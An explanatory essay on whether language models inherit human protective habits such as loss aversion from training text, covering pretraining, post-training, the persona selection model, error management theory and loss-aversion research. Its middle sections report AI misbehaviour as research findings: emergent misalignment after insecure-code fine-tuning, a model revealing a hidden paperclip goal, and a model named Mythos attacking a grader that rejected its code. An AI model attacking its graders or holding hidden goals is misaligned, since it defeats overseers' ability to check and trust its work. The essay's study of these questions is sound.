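# Whether language models inherit evolved human safeguards from the text they are trained on

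## How language models are trained, and what an evolved safeguard is

Language models are computer programs that learn to produce text by predicting it, one small piece at a time, in a very large collection of mostly human writing. The people who wrote it share certain protective habits. They weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, avoid things that might make them ill, punish partners who treat them unfairly and hesitate before steps they cannot undo. Biologists and psychologists often attribute these habits partly to natural selection. Transmission is the possibility that a model acquires such a habit from the text and shows it in its own behaviour, beyond just containing the information that people behave this way.

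Whether language models inherit human safeguards matters in practice because models now run commands, search the web and edit files as well as write text. The question is hard to settle because a finished assistant has gone through several kinds of training, and only the first consists mainly of imitating human text.

### One sentence through next-word prediction

A model starts as a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random values. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, tunes them. The training text might include the sentence "The milk smelled sour, so she poured it down the sink." Software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, this example treats every word as one token. Given the first word, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It does the same given the first two words,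 and so on to the full stop.

Suppose a model has been given the text "The milk smelled sour, so she". An untrained model spreads its probability about evenly, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it gives the true next word, "poured", about one chance in 100,000. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true word, which here is about 11.5. At a probability of 2 per cent it would be 3.9, and at 60 per cent only 0.5. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, describes the loss as how "surprised" the model is by the word that actually follows. At the next position, the model is given the true word, whatever it predicted. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss.

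The word-by-word steps add up to a claim about whole sentences. By the chain rule of probability, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives in its account of language modelling, the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so lowering the total loss is the same as making the sentences people wrote more probable.

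Writers whose characters smell sour milk mostly have them pour it away or complain about it, and a model gets the lowest loss when its predictions match that pattern. It has to learn the pattern from the text, because nobody gives it a rule about milk and "so she drank it" is as grammatical as "so she poured it". Training puts the same pressure on its predictions for a trader's account of a bad week or a letter to a business partner who cheated. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a model must simulate the characters in dialogue and fiction, with their goals and traits, to predict the text accurately.

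To make a trained model write, software draws one token from the predicted distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Barolo gives an example in which, after "The study found that", a model might assign 8 per cent to "participants", 6 to "women", 5 to "men", 3 to "students" and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. Because the draw is usually random, the same question can get different answers. An experimenter who wants to know a model's tendency has to ask the question many times or read the probabilities directly.

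Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. For example, Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing similar phrases. This is a reasonable continuation, because the request could easily come from a list of exercises. A base model can still serve as a rudimentary assistant if the prompt is written as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, because the most likely continuation is then the assistant's reply. It can equally well continue a gambler's diary. A base model's level of caution should therefore depend largely on whose writing the prompt resembles.

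"Mostly human writing" also needs a qualification in 2026, because some models train on trillions of tokens of synthetic text, which is generated by software, usually another model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six fully open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, counts about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in the pretraining text, some of them generated to show planning or the weighing of alternatives. Four of the six models trained on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) lists over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them made by rephrasing web text. Rephrasing a story about someone pouring sour milk down the sink presumably changes the wording but keeps the action. At the extreme, *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained only on synthetic text, which was grown from about 50,000 Wikipedia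 articles. Human habits could reach such models only indirectly, through the synthetic text.

### What post-training adds

Post-training is all the training a developer does after pretraining to turn a base model into a useful assistant. It usually begins with instruction-tuning, a kind of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example pairs an instruction with a good response, and the loss is the same as in pretraining. By Barolo's account, InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 successor to GPT-3, used roughly 13,000 human-written demonstrations. Developers now often use millions, many of them synthetic. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this step as eliciting and formatting what the base model already has, more than teaching it new abilities. The model still behaves very differently afterwards. For example, it now answers the request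 about the moon.

Because a demonstration shows only one good answer, developers use human preferences to teach a model which of two answers is better. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how this was done for InstructGPT. Paid raters ranked several outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output the raters would prefer, then used its scores in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The whole procedure used less than 2 per cent of the computing power and data used in pretraining, which OpenAI took as a reason to think that it mainly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

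The raters complicate any test of whether a model inherited a safeguard from its pretraining text. They have human habits of caution and fairness, and their rankings bring human judgement into the model a second time, by a route other than imitation. A developer's written guidelines for raters can do the same. If a finished assistant refuses a reckless request, the refusal may come from the pretraining text, the raters' preferences or company policy, and researchers cannot tell which from the behaviour alone.

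In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a program replaces the human judge. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, and the program checks whether the answer is right or the tests pass. To make a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, developers typically start with a small set of worked solutions and then reward correct answers. In pretraining, a model learns to match what people wrote, but here it trains on its own outputs and its score depends on success, so it gains nothing by resembling a human. One would expect this training to weaken inherited habits that lower the score and to put little direct pressure on those that don't affect it.

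This part of training has grown. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when models are used. So the 2 per cent figure from 2022 can't be assumed to hold for current models, although pretraining still took most of the computing power for *K2-Horizon*.

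The last addition is tool use, which lets a model act as an agent. Without tools, a model asked about today's weather in Vienna can only reply that it lacks the information or make something up. With tools, it writes a structured request, other software carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model continues from. An agent repeats this loop, checking results and choosing the next call, until the task is done. For *K2-Horizon*, the developers trained separate versions of the largest model for five areas of work, including search and tool use. Each version acted in an environment such as a sandbox or a search engine, and a verifier scored the outcome. The developers then merged the versions into one model. When a model uses tools, its mistakes can have effects outside the conversation, such as the loss of a file if it runs a command that deletes one.

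The stages of training are not fully separate. The *K2-Horizon* team put records of agents at work into a middle phase between pretraining and post-training, and warn that checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from that phase have an advantage over ordinary base models. A model labelled "base" may therefore have seen a good deal of assistant behaviour. Open releases make it possible to check this. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the release of checkpoints from every major stage, which lets anyone give the same test to the same model before and after each one.

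### What counts as an evolved safeguard

An evolved safeguard is a human disposition that plausibly spread because it protected people who had it from harmful mistakes. The disposition must be widespread, since a habit found in only one profession or country more likely has a local cause. It must also reduce the risk of a specific harmful mistake. Finally, there must be some evidence that natural selection, and not only culture, produced it. This could be signs of the disposition in infants, distant societies or other animals, or a correct prediction that would not follow from a cultural explanation.

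The condition about selection is the hardest to meet. The psychologists Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, predicted from evolutionary reasoning that women would underestimate men's willingness to commit, because trusting a man who then left had been more harmful than doubting one who would have stayed. They tested 217 undergraduates, and on a seven-point scale women rated men's avoidance of commitment at 4.52 on average, while men rated it at 3.96. This matched the prediction, which is better evidence than an explanation made up afterwards. But the participants had had about eighteen years to absorb opinions about men and commitment, so a cultural account also fits the ratings, and the ratings don't show which sex was right.

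How selection could build such a disposition is still theoretical. An essay in the magazine Asterisk presents the ideas of Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly fixed part that supplies the signals to learn from, such as pain, the taste of food or the pleasure of play. Neuroscientists have yet to confirm the details, but the contrast with language models does not depend on them, because developers do not build a model around inborn signals of this kind. Any safeguard a model has must therefore have come from text or from what developers did later.

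Four dispositions are the main candidates for evolved safeguards. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more than an equal gain, guards against risking things one can't do without. Disgust-based caution keeps people from eating, touching or approaching what might carry disease, which guards against infections they can't foresee. Reciprocity means answering kindness with kindness and unfairness with punishment, even when doing so leaves one worse off. Without it a person is easy to exploit, and may also lose good partners by failing to repay them. Reluctance to take irreversible action guards against closing off options while important information is still missing.

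### Why a safeguard can also be a bias

Each of these habits also causes errors. People turn down bets worth taking, throw away good food and put off safe decisions. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) explains why natural selection would preserve habits that cause such errors. A smoke detector that goes off over burnt toast is a nuisance, but one insensitive enough never to do so might also miss a fire.

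Suppose 5 of 100 situations are dangerous. Missing a danger causes 100 units of harm, a false alarm causes 1, and a timely response prevents all harm. The table compares four rules, two of which rely on an imperfect cue, such as a rustle in the grass. The rates for these two are invented for the example. Responding only to clear signs catches 80 per cent of dangers and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of safe situations, while responding even to faint signs catches 98 per cent and gives a false alarm in 40 per cent.

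| Rule | Dangers missed | False alarms | Total errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never respond | 5 | 0 | 5 | 500 |
| Respond to clear signs | 1 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 109.5 |
| Respond to faint signs | 0.1 | 38 | 38.1 | 48 |
| Always respond | 0 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Never responding produces the fewest errors but by far the largest loss. Always responding is wrong 95 times in 100, yet its loss is less than a fifth as large. Of the four rules, the one with the smallest loss responds readily and is wrong 38 times.

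If the chance of danger is p, the average loss is 100 × p from ignoring it and 1 × (1 − p) from responding. Responding is therefore better whenever p exceeds 1/101, just under 1 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance is well above that. Nesse counts the loss from responding even when the danger is real, because running away takes energy either way. This gives a slightly simpler rule, that responding is worthwhile when p is greater than the loss from responding divided by the loss from a miss. In his example, a lion attack means a loss of 10,000 calories and fleeing uses 100, so it is worth fleeing from any noise with more than a 1 per cent chance of being a lion. He concludes that 99 per cent of such flights will be false alarms, but that figure holds only for noises right at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to be a lion, so the share of false alarms across all flights would be lower.

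Haselton and Buss applied the same reasoning to judgement in their error management theory. With a given amount of information, a decision-maker can make one kind of error rarer only by making the other more common, and selection should favour whichever error has been less harmful over many generations. For example, people sometimes mistake a stick for a snake, which is harmless, but rarely mistake a snake for a stick (Johnson et al., 2013). Haselton and Buss (2003) therefore argue that a bias, meaning a lean in one direction, is not necessarily a flaw. Whether it is one depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

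Haselton and Nettle (2006) apply this reasoning to biases ranging from judgements of when an approaching object will arrive to expectations about one's social future. Such broad use calls for care, because almost any bias can look sensible if the losses from each error are chosen afterwards. Formal work limits that choice somewhat. In the model of *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, the degree of bias depends on the difference between the losses from the two errors, while investment in telling danger from safety depends on their sum. Large and roughly equal losses should therefore produce sharper senses but no particular bias towards caution.

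How well a cautious rule works depends on how closely present losses match the ones it suits. If the dangers in the table fall from 5 in 100 situations to 1 in 200, responding to faint signs leads to a loss of about 41 per 100 situations, and responding only to clear signs leads to a loss of about 20. The jumpy rule, which responds to faint signs, is then the worse one. People have this problem when they keep old fears in safe surroundings. A language model that had picked up the jumpy rule from text would have it too, in any task where false alarms cause large losses or dangers are rare.

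McKay and Efferson distinguish cautious behaviour from biased belief. A person who hears a noise may accurately put the chance of a lion at 5 per cent and run anyway, while another may run because they greatly overestimate that chance. An observer who records only the running cannot tell the two apart. Similarly, when a model declines a risky step, its stated probabilities may be accurate or inflated, and an experiment has to elicit them separately from its choices to find out.

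## The argument that safeguards pass through text, premise by premise

For a working assistant to have a safeguard that it got from text, five things must be true:

1. People have evolved safeguards.
2. These safeguards leave regular traces in what people write.
3. A model that predicts the writing learns the traces as patterns governing its own output, and not only as facts about people.
4. The assistant that post-training produces draws on those patterns.
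5. The patterns still operate when the model acts through tools, and after further training.

If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. The first premise matters least, because text would pass on a purely cultural habit just as easily. Doubts about whether natural selection produced loss aversion, for example, bear more on what to call the habit than on whether a model could acquire it.

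### What people leave out when they write

Plenty of writing records caution directly. Manuals tell readers to back up their files before an upgrade, and parents ask on forums whether a rash needs a doctor. *Alignment By Default?* (2026), a Cosmos Institute essay arguing that models pick up human norms in pretraining, adds that ordinary language is full of judgements of good and bad. Someone who makes an excuse, for example, admits that a rule applied and asks for an exception. A model can't predict what follows an excuse without learning something about the rule.

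But people mostly write about what is unusual, and avoiding harm without incident rarely makes a good story. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 walkers come to an icy path. 950 go round by the road and 50 cross the ice, and 5 of those who cross fall. If 1 per cent of those who went round write about it, along with 10 per cent of those who crossed safely and everyone who fell, there will be about 19 written accounts. The walker crosses the ice in half of these accounts, though only 5 per cent of the real walkers did. Of the crossings in the accounts, 53 per cent end in a fall, compared with 10 per cent of the real crossings.

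A model trained on these accounts would cross the ice ten times as often as real walkers if it copied what the people in them do. If it instead used the accounts to judge the danger, it would overestimate the risk of falling about fivefold, and might be more careful than people are. Byrnes similarly notes in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that training text differs systematically from human behaviour because much of it is fiction or dumps of data. Fiction is also biased towards risk, because a story has little plot if everyone avoids danger.

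The gap is probably widest for reluctance to take irreversible action, because when people hold back, usually nothing happens. It should be narrower for losses and unfair treatment, which people complain about at length. Some caution also gets into text as a detail in a story about something else, such as someone pouring sour milk down the sink.

### The persona selection model

Anthropic's persona selection model, which Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah set out in February 2026, is the most detailed account of how patterns in text could come to govern a model's behaviour. On this account, a model learns in pretraining to simulate many personas, which are characters with typical traits. They include real people, fictional characters and AI systems. For example, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story about Linda, who wants a job reference from an ex-colleague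 and doesn't know that he is after the same job. In the model's continuation, he gives her a lukewarm reference to protect his own chances.

Post-training then works like an update on evidence. The base model starts with a spread of possibilities for what the assistant is like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example raises the probability of the characters who would have responded that way and lowers the probability of the others. In symbols:

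P(persona | response) ∝ P(response | persona) × P(persona)

Suppose a base model assigns equal probability to the assistant being careful or reckless, and a training example shows the assistant asking before it deletes a folder. If a careful character would ask 60 per cent of the time and a reckless one 10 per cent, the example raises the probability that the assistant is careful from 50 to 86 per cent, and a second such example raises it to 97 per cent. If careful people in the pretraining text also tend to turn down bad bets, the assistant should become more likely to turn them down too, even though no example mentioned betting. An assistant could acquire a human safeguard this way without anyone training it to.

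Evidence that traits spread like this comes from fine-tuning on narrow tasks. After researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models expressed a wish to harm people, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and said there were 38 US states. Anthropic's explanation is that a person who shows one behavior in each pair is more likely to show the other. The broader change did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, which fits this explanation because writing bad code on request is no sign of bad character.

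These explanations came after the results, and the persona account could perhaps have fitted the opposite result too. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that had become a well-meaning but sloppy programmer would also have looked like a persona. Two findings do support the account. Malicious answers became more common than in the same model before fine-tuning, which is the right comparison, and the bird names are hard to explain in any other way. Still, a correct prediction made in advance would be stronger evidence.

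Lu and colleagues, whose work Anthropic cites, found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base versions of those models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. When the researchers steered models away from the assistant by adding a chosen pattern to their internal activity, the models seemed to stop identifying as AI assistants. This suggests that post-training made the assistant largely out of characters the base model already had.

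Marks, Lindsey and Olah raise several doubts themselves. Internal features that a model keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers will mostly find evidence that supports the account. Some features do seem to be new after post-training. They made up less than 1 per cent of features in one study, but they often relate to behaviour such as refusing requests. An assistant's refusals look a lot like caution, but they may come from these new features, so they are poor evidence of an inherited safeguard.

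The character that post-training selects may also lack the safeguard. The assistant is an AI, and models draw on the AIs in their training text as well as the people. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. A fictional robot may feel no disgust and have nothing to lose, so the more an assistant resembles one, the weaker the case that it has human caution.

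It is also unclear whether the assistant character explains everything an AI assistant does. On one extreme view, the underlying model has alien goals and only plays the assistant, so a safeguard that belonged to the character could vanish when the model stopped playing it. On the opposite view, the model has no goals and runs the character as an operating system runs a program. Between these extremes, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for example to whichever one keeps the user engaged, even if none of the characters has that aim.

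One experiment counts against the strictest version of the operating-system view. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a dice puzzle of a kind the model prefers, and tails meant a plan for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variants it favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had changed the model's predictions of the user's words, so a tendency that appears outside the assistant's own lines did not necessarily come from pretraining.

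The authors think much more post-training could produce goals that aren't based on any character. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, and it seems to them that the persona account predicted behaviour as well as before, but they report no measurement.

### Alignment by default

The Cosmos Institute essay makes a bolder claim on similar grounds. It argues that pretraining gives a model a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and what counts as reasonable, and that post-training selects within this prior. According to the essay, a model is unlikely to learn human norms and remain indifferent to them, because it becomes competent by learning language, which is full of norms.

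Models would also inherit bad conduct. When another model grading its code rejected it, Mythos, a model Anthropic described in April 2026, tried to attack the grader. The essay compares this kind of behaviour to a desperate professional taking shortcuts. If the comparison is right, models learn both people's safeguards and how people abandon them under pressure.

The essay considers the objection that an actor who plays saints and villains equally well is not necessarily a saint. It replies that a model trained on the full range of human conduct has still learned the norms, which post-training can then select. This is a fair defence of the claim that an assistant can draw on human patterns, but it gives little reason to expect those patterns to hold in situations that post-training never covered.

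The essay also names two findings that would refute it. One is a base model whose behaviour was equally human however the prompt was framed. The other is an agent that had never trained on anything human, yet was as easy to align through post-training as one that had. Showing that a base model's behaviour does vary with the framing proves little, because an actor's behaviour also changes with the script.

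### A predictor need not resemble what it predicts

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the step from predicting people to resembling them. The internet probably contains lists that give the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Anyone can write such a list by choosing the primes first, but a model would have to factor the product to predict them. Predicting a particular text can therefore take far more ability than writing one like it. A model can also predict people's mistakes without being as prone to them, just as an actress can reproduce a man's errors on stage without being as error-prone as he is. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if models trained to predict people ended up thinking the way people do.

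This argument only partly weakens the case for transmission. Users only encounter an assistant's behavior, so if the model imitates a person throughout, they have to live with the resulting errors. The argument does undermine inferences from familiar situations to new ones. If the model is like the actress, it predicts what a person would do by some method other than the person's habit, and that method may fail in situations where the habit would still work.

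Some readers who replied to the post disputed its last step. The training task is prediction, but that doesn't determine what kind of system training produces, and simulating a person may be a good way to predict one. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that, at the level where a model predicts the next token, a person predicts the next piece of sensory input. Predicting sensory input doesn't stop people from having fears. Yudkowsky's best answer is probably his example of a flint handaxe, in which someone can predict how the flint will chip without working anything like a flint. A model might likewise use a rule about milk to predict that a character will throw out sour milk, with nothing inside it that works like disgust.

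Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments, two of them Yudkowsky's, that a very advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction. But an imitator could pose no threat of extinction and still lack the human dislike of losses.

### Behaviour without the drives behind it

Byrnes agrees that pretraining copies human behaviour, and thinks it does so more directly than people copy each other. When the next letter in a text is "a", training makes the model more likely to write "a" in that context. A brain can't turn predictions into actions this directly, because predicting the sound of someone else's voice differs from moving one's own mouth. People imitate others when they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because an admired friend does it, and may lose interest if someone they despise does it.

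Byrnes argues that wants trace back to innate drives. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he imagines a person with no social drives watching a man queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queueing leads to ice cream but doesn't want to queue unless they already like ice cream. Facts about what other people do or feel don't create a motive by themselves. Byrnes thinks this is why psychologists who try to teach psychopaths to care about others end up teaching them to fake empathy better.

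Post-training may not supply the missing drives. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, in an essay arguing that AI is easy to control, compare developers to an innate reward system. Byrnes replies in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that training on human feedback approximates adults' preferences, which are related to innate drives but not the same. The drive behind laughter, for example, may involve hormones and signals in the hypothalamus, whereas a reward model roughly captures an adult's sense of humour. Similarly, a rater who marks down a reckless answer gives the model a verdict without the fear that may have led to it.

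He also points out that brains keep expectations and desires apart. A pretrained model has no such clear division. If it gives "poured" a high probability after the sour milk, nothing in its code separately records a desire for the milk to be gone.

Today's models may still have human tendencies. Byrnes writes that human-like desires, habits and beliefs "come along for the ride" when a model learns the behaviour they underlie, and he credits imitation with 99 per cent of current models' skilled behaviour. He illustrates this with made-up figures for the chance that a model produces a difficult proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 per cent after pretraining, 1 per cent after training on feedback and 30 per cent after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for 95 per cent of the improvement, or 47 of about 49.5 factors of ten. But users would notice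 the effect of post-training far more, because it raises the success rate from 0.1 to 30 per cent.

Byrnes worries about the growth of training that rewards success. Raters can't tell lasting kindness from kindness that will end as soon as betrayal is advantageous, so their feedback can't separate the two. He expects rewards for completing tasks to favour the kindness that won't last. This argument is a sketch rather than a measurement, and in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) he directs most of his concern at future systems that differ systematically from current language models. His reasoning still applies to caution today. If caution never reduces a model's reward during training, we can't tell from its behaviour there whether it would remain cautious when caution did reduce its reward.

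The best reply to Byrnes is that behaviour can be reliable without a drive. Anthropic argues that training tends to reuse what a model already has, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different animals. A well-learned character already provides a way of acting in many situations, so later training may adapt it and leave most of it in place. Byrnes could answer that human safeguards depend on bodily signals, which arrive whether or not anyone is thinking about danger. Text contains only what people wrote about those signals.

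### Description, behaviour and mechanism

Part of this disagreement is about what a model would have to copy. It might copy a description, such as the knowledge that hot pans burn and that people let go of them. It might copy the behaviour of letting go. Or it might copy the mechanism that makes the behaviour reliable, which in people is pain together with a reflex that moves the hand before they have time to think.

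People born unable to feel pain can have a description of it, but they lack the mechanism. They know that injury is bad and they don't want to be hurt, but they still bite their tongues, burn themselves and walk on broken bones. Some ruin their joints because nothing prompts them to shift their weight. They can partly make up for this with rules, such as testing the bathwater with a thermometer and checking their feet for cuts, but a rule helps only if they have thought of the danger and remember to follow it.

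A model that has the description of a safeguard and some of the behaviour, but not the mechanism, should fail much as people who feel no pain do. It would be careful when the prompt drew attention to a danger, but not in the middle of a long task when nothing did. The comparison is inexact because people who feel no pain still have other motives for following their rules, such as fear of disability.

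A novelist, by contrast, can write cowardice whenever a scene needs it, and she may be brave herself. That seems to support Yudkowsky. But if software carried out whatever her coward decided, its actions would depend on the coward's character rather than hers. An agent built on a language model works in roughly this way. The coward would be only as consistent as her writing, though, and a new scene or a different plot could make him brave. Marks, Lindsey and Olah describe a similar risk, in which a model continues a story about a helpful assistant that slowly becomes corrupt, although the assistant never planned to.

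What a model writes about itself can't show which of these it has copied. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained how the craving evolved and wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". The description was good, but the model has no body that needs sugar. A mechanism in a model would only have to detect danger in many different situations and change what the model does. It would not have to involve pain or feeling. Some researchers look for such a mechanism in models' internal representations of emotions.

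### Five tests

Each test below rules out a different way a model could look cautious without having inherited a safeguard. People abandon their own safeguards when the incentive is strong enough, so models should be judged against human performance, where it is known, rather than perfection.

1. The tendency appears in the base model. If it appears only after post-training, the likelier source is the raters or the developer's policy, and the tendency may be useful without being inherited. A base model's behaviour depends on whose writing the prompt resembles, so this test needs many different prompts. It also needs a model that has not already trained on records of assistants at work.

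2. It responds to the right features in new situations. A model's caution about an icy path should increase with the height of the drop beside it and decrease as the way round gets longer. It should not depend on whether the prompt contains the word "danger". The situation must also differ from those in the training text, because otherwise the model may just be repeating what it has read.

3. It holds when it costs something. A model that recommends caution when caution is free may only be describing what people approve of. The cost could be money in a game, a lower score on a task or a slower route to what the user asked for.

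4. It shows in actions as well as answers. A model might advise a user to make a backup before deleting a folder, and then delete one without a backup when it has the tools to do so. Researchers have to measure the advice and the action separately.

5. It survives further training. Researchers can give a model the same test before and after fine-tuning it on unrelated work, or before and after reinforcement learning that rewards only success. A tendency that disappears after a little training on another subject offers weak protection, because companies often train a model further before they put it to work.

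## Loss aversion in people and in models

Loss aversion is the easiest of the four dispositions to quantify, because a single gamble can reveal it. A coin toss that pays $6 on tails and costs $5 on heads is worth 50 cents on average, but someone who weighs losses heavily will turn it down.

### The value function and λ

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually what they have now, and not by the total wealth it leaves them with. The 1992 version gives each outcome x a value:

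v(x) = xᵅ for a gain

v(x) = −λ(−x)ᵅ for a loss

The loss-aversion coefficient λ is the weight people give a loss divided by the weight they give a gain of the same size. The exponent α controls how quickly people's sensitivity falls as amounts grow. Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at 0.88, which means people value $200 about 1.84 times as much as $100.

For amounts as close as $5 and $6, the curve hardly matters, so α can be taken as 1. The coin toss is then worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × λ × 5. A person with a λ of 1.96 values it at 3 − 4.9, or −1.9, and refuses, while a person with a λ of 1.07 values it at about +0.3 and accepts. The choice changes at a λ of 1.2, or only slightly lower, at 1.17, if α is 0.88.

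Risk aversion is a more general dislike of uncertainty, and it doesn't require a loss. Someone who takes $5 for certain over an even chance of $12 or nothing is risk-averse, but λ has no effect on the choice because neither option leaves them worse off. Economists traditionally explain risk aversion by saying that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. This explanation works badly for small bets. Zeif and Yechiam (2022) point out in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* that anyone who refused small bets for this reason would have to be implausibly cautious about large ones.

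Diminishing sensitivity means that the curve flattens as gains and losses grow. The difference between losing $10 and losing $20 feels bigger than the difference between losing $1,010 and losing $1,020. This makes people cautious about gains but willing to gamble to avoid losses.

The endowment effect is people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would have paid for it, often more than twice as much. Loss aversion is a common explanation, because selling something means losing it. But Zeif and Yechiam found only a weak correlation between the two, and found an endowment effect even in people who showed no loss aversion in lotteries, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

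Measuring the loss-aversion parameter λ requires gambles with both a possible gain and a possible loss. If every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies all of them. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a comparison of reasoning and conversational models, notes that researchers can't use such choices to distinguish a strong dislike of losses from a habit of choosing decisively.

### How large λ is in people

For thirty years, the standard estimate was that people weigh losses 2.25 times as heavily as equal gains. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, trace this figure to 25 graduate students at elite universities on the American west coast, who answered lottery questions with no money at stake. Brown and colleagues collected 607 estimates from 150 articles, and about 94 per cent were above 1. In the published version, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024)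 estimate the mean at 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value is between 1.82 and 2.10.

Two other analyses found much lower values of λ. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) used only experiments with available raw data, fitted the same model to all of them and got an average of 1.31 from 19 estimates. Yechiam and Zeif (2025) reanalysed the data of Brown and colleagues. For lotteries with equal-sized gains and losses in no particular order, they found a λ of only 1.07, according to *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026).

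| Estimate | λ | Value of the $6/$5 coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 2.25 | −2.6 |
| Brown and colleagues | 1.96 | −1.9 |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart | 1.31 | −0.3 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | +0.3 |

Much of the gap seems to come from the design of the tests. A popular method pairs a fixed gain with a series of rising losses. In one such test, the gain was $100 and the losses were $10, $25, $50 and $100. Three of the four losses are smaller than the gain, so a person who answered at random would have an average λ of 3.47, by Zeif and Yechiam's calculation. Averaging across people also raises the figure. A person with a λ of 2 and another with a λ of 0.5 have exactly opposite tendencies, but the mean of their λs is 1.25.

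Zeif and Yechiam removed these features one at a time. With a gain of $6 and losses rising from $2 to $7, the mean λ was 1.59. Shuffling the same offers lowered it to 1.32. They then gave a new group losses spread evenly around the gain, from $4 to $8, and the mean fell to 0.92. Half of this group accepted an even bet of $6 against $6, compared with 23 per cent in the first experiment.

Loss aversion also depended on the size of the stakes. Across five studies with 2,001 participants, Zeif and Yechiam found no loss aversion for small amounts, a mean loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.16 for losses averaging $40, and 1.54 for amounts such as $100. If they are right, the human safeguard is mainly a reluctance to risk sizeable sums, and a test with a few dollars at stake should find little loss aversion in people or in a model that had copied them perfectly.

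### Whether it evolved

The best-known evidence that loss aversion evolved comes from six capuchin monkeys. In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) taught them to trade aluminium discs for food and let them choose between two experimenters. In the main comparison, described in *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys*, one experimenter showed a single piece of apple and added a second half the time, while the other showed two pieces and took one away half the time. Both gave one and a half pieces on average, but the monkeys preferred the experimenter who sometimes added a piece.

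This choice shows that the monkeys judged the food against what they had first seen. Either a taste for bonuses or an aversion to losses could explain it, so Chen and colleagues tested which it was. They concluded that the monkeys weighed losses more heavily than comparable gains. The monkeys had never traded before the study, so they could hardly have learned loss aversion from trading. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that it may predate the last common ancestor of capuchins and humans, about 40 million years ago.

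Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008) disagree. In *On Loss Aversion in Capuchin Monkeys*, they report three experiments with monkeys and humans that fit a simpler explanation, that the options differed in how long the animal had to wait for its food. A trader who removes a piece before handing over the rest may well take longer, and an impatient monkey would then avoid that trader even if it did not care about the loss.

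The evidence from other animals is mixed. Rats and pigeons also depart from standard economic theory when they gamble, but Chen and colleagues note that prospect theory doesn't explain how. *An asymmetry of treatment between lotteries involving gains and losses* reports that two rhesus monkeys sought risk strongly when they faced losses and were neutral or slightly cautious about gains. That matches the shape of the human curve but doesn't measure λ. A review, *Nonhuman gamblers*, adds that similar habits in different species could come from a shared ancestor or have evolved separately.

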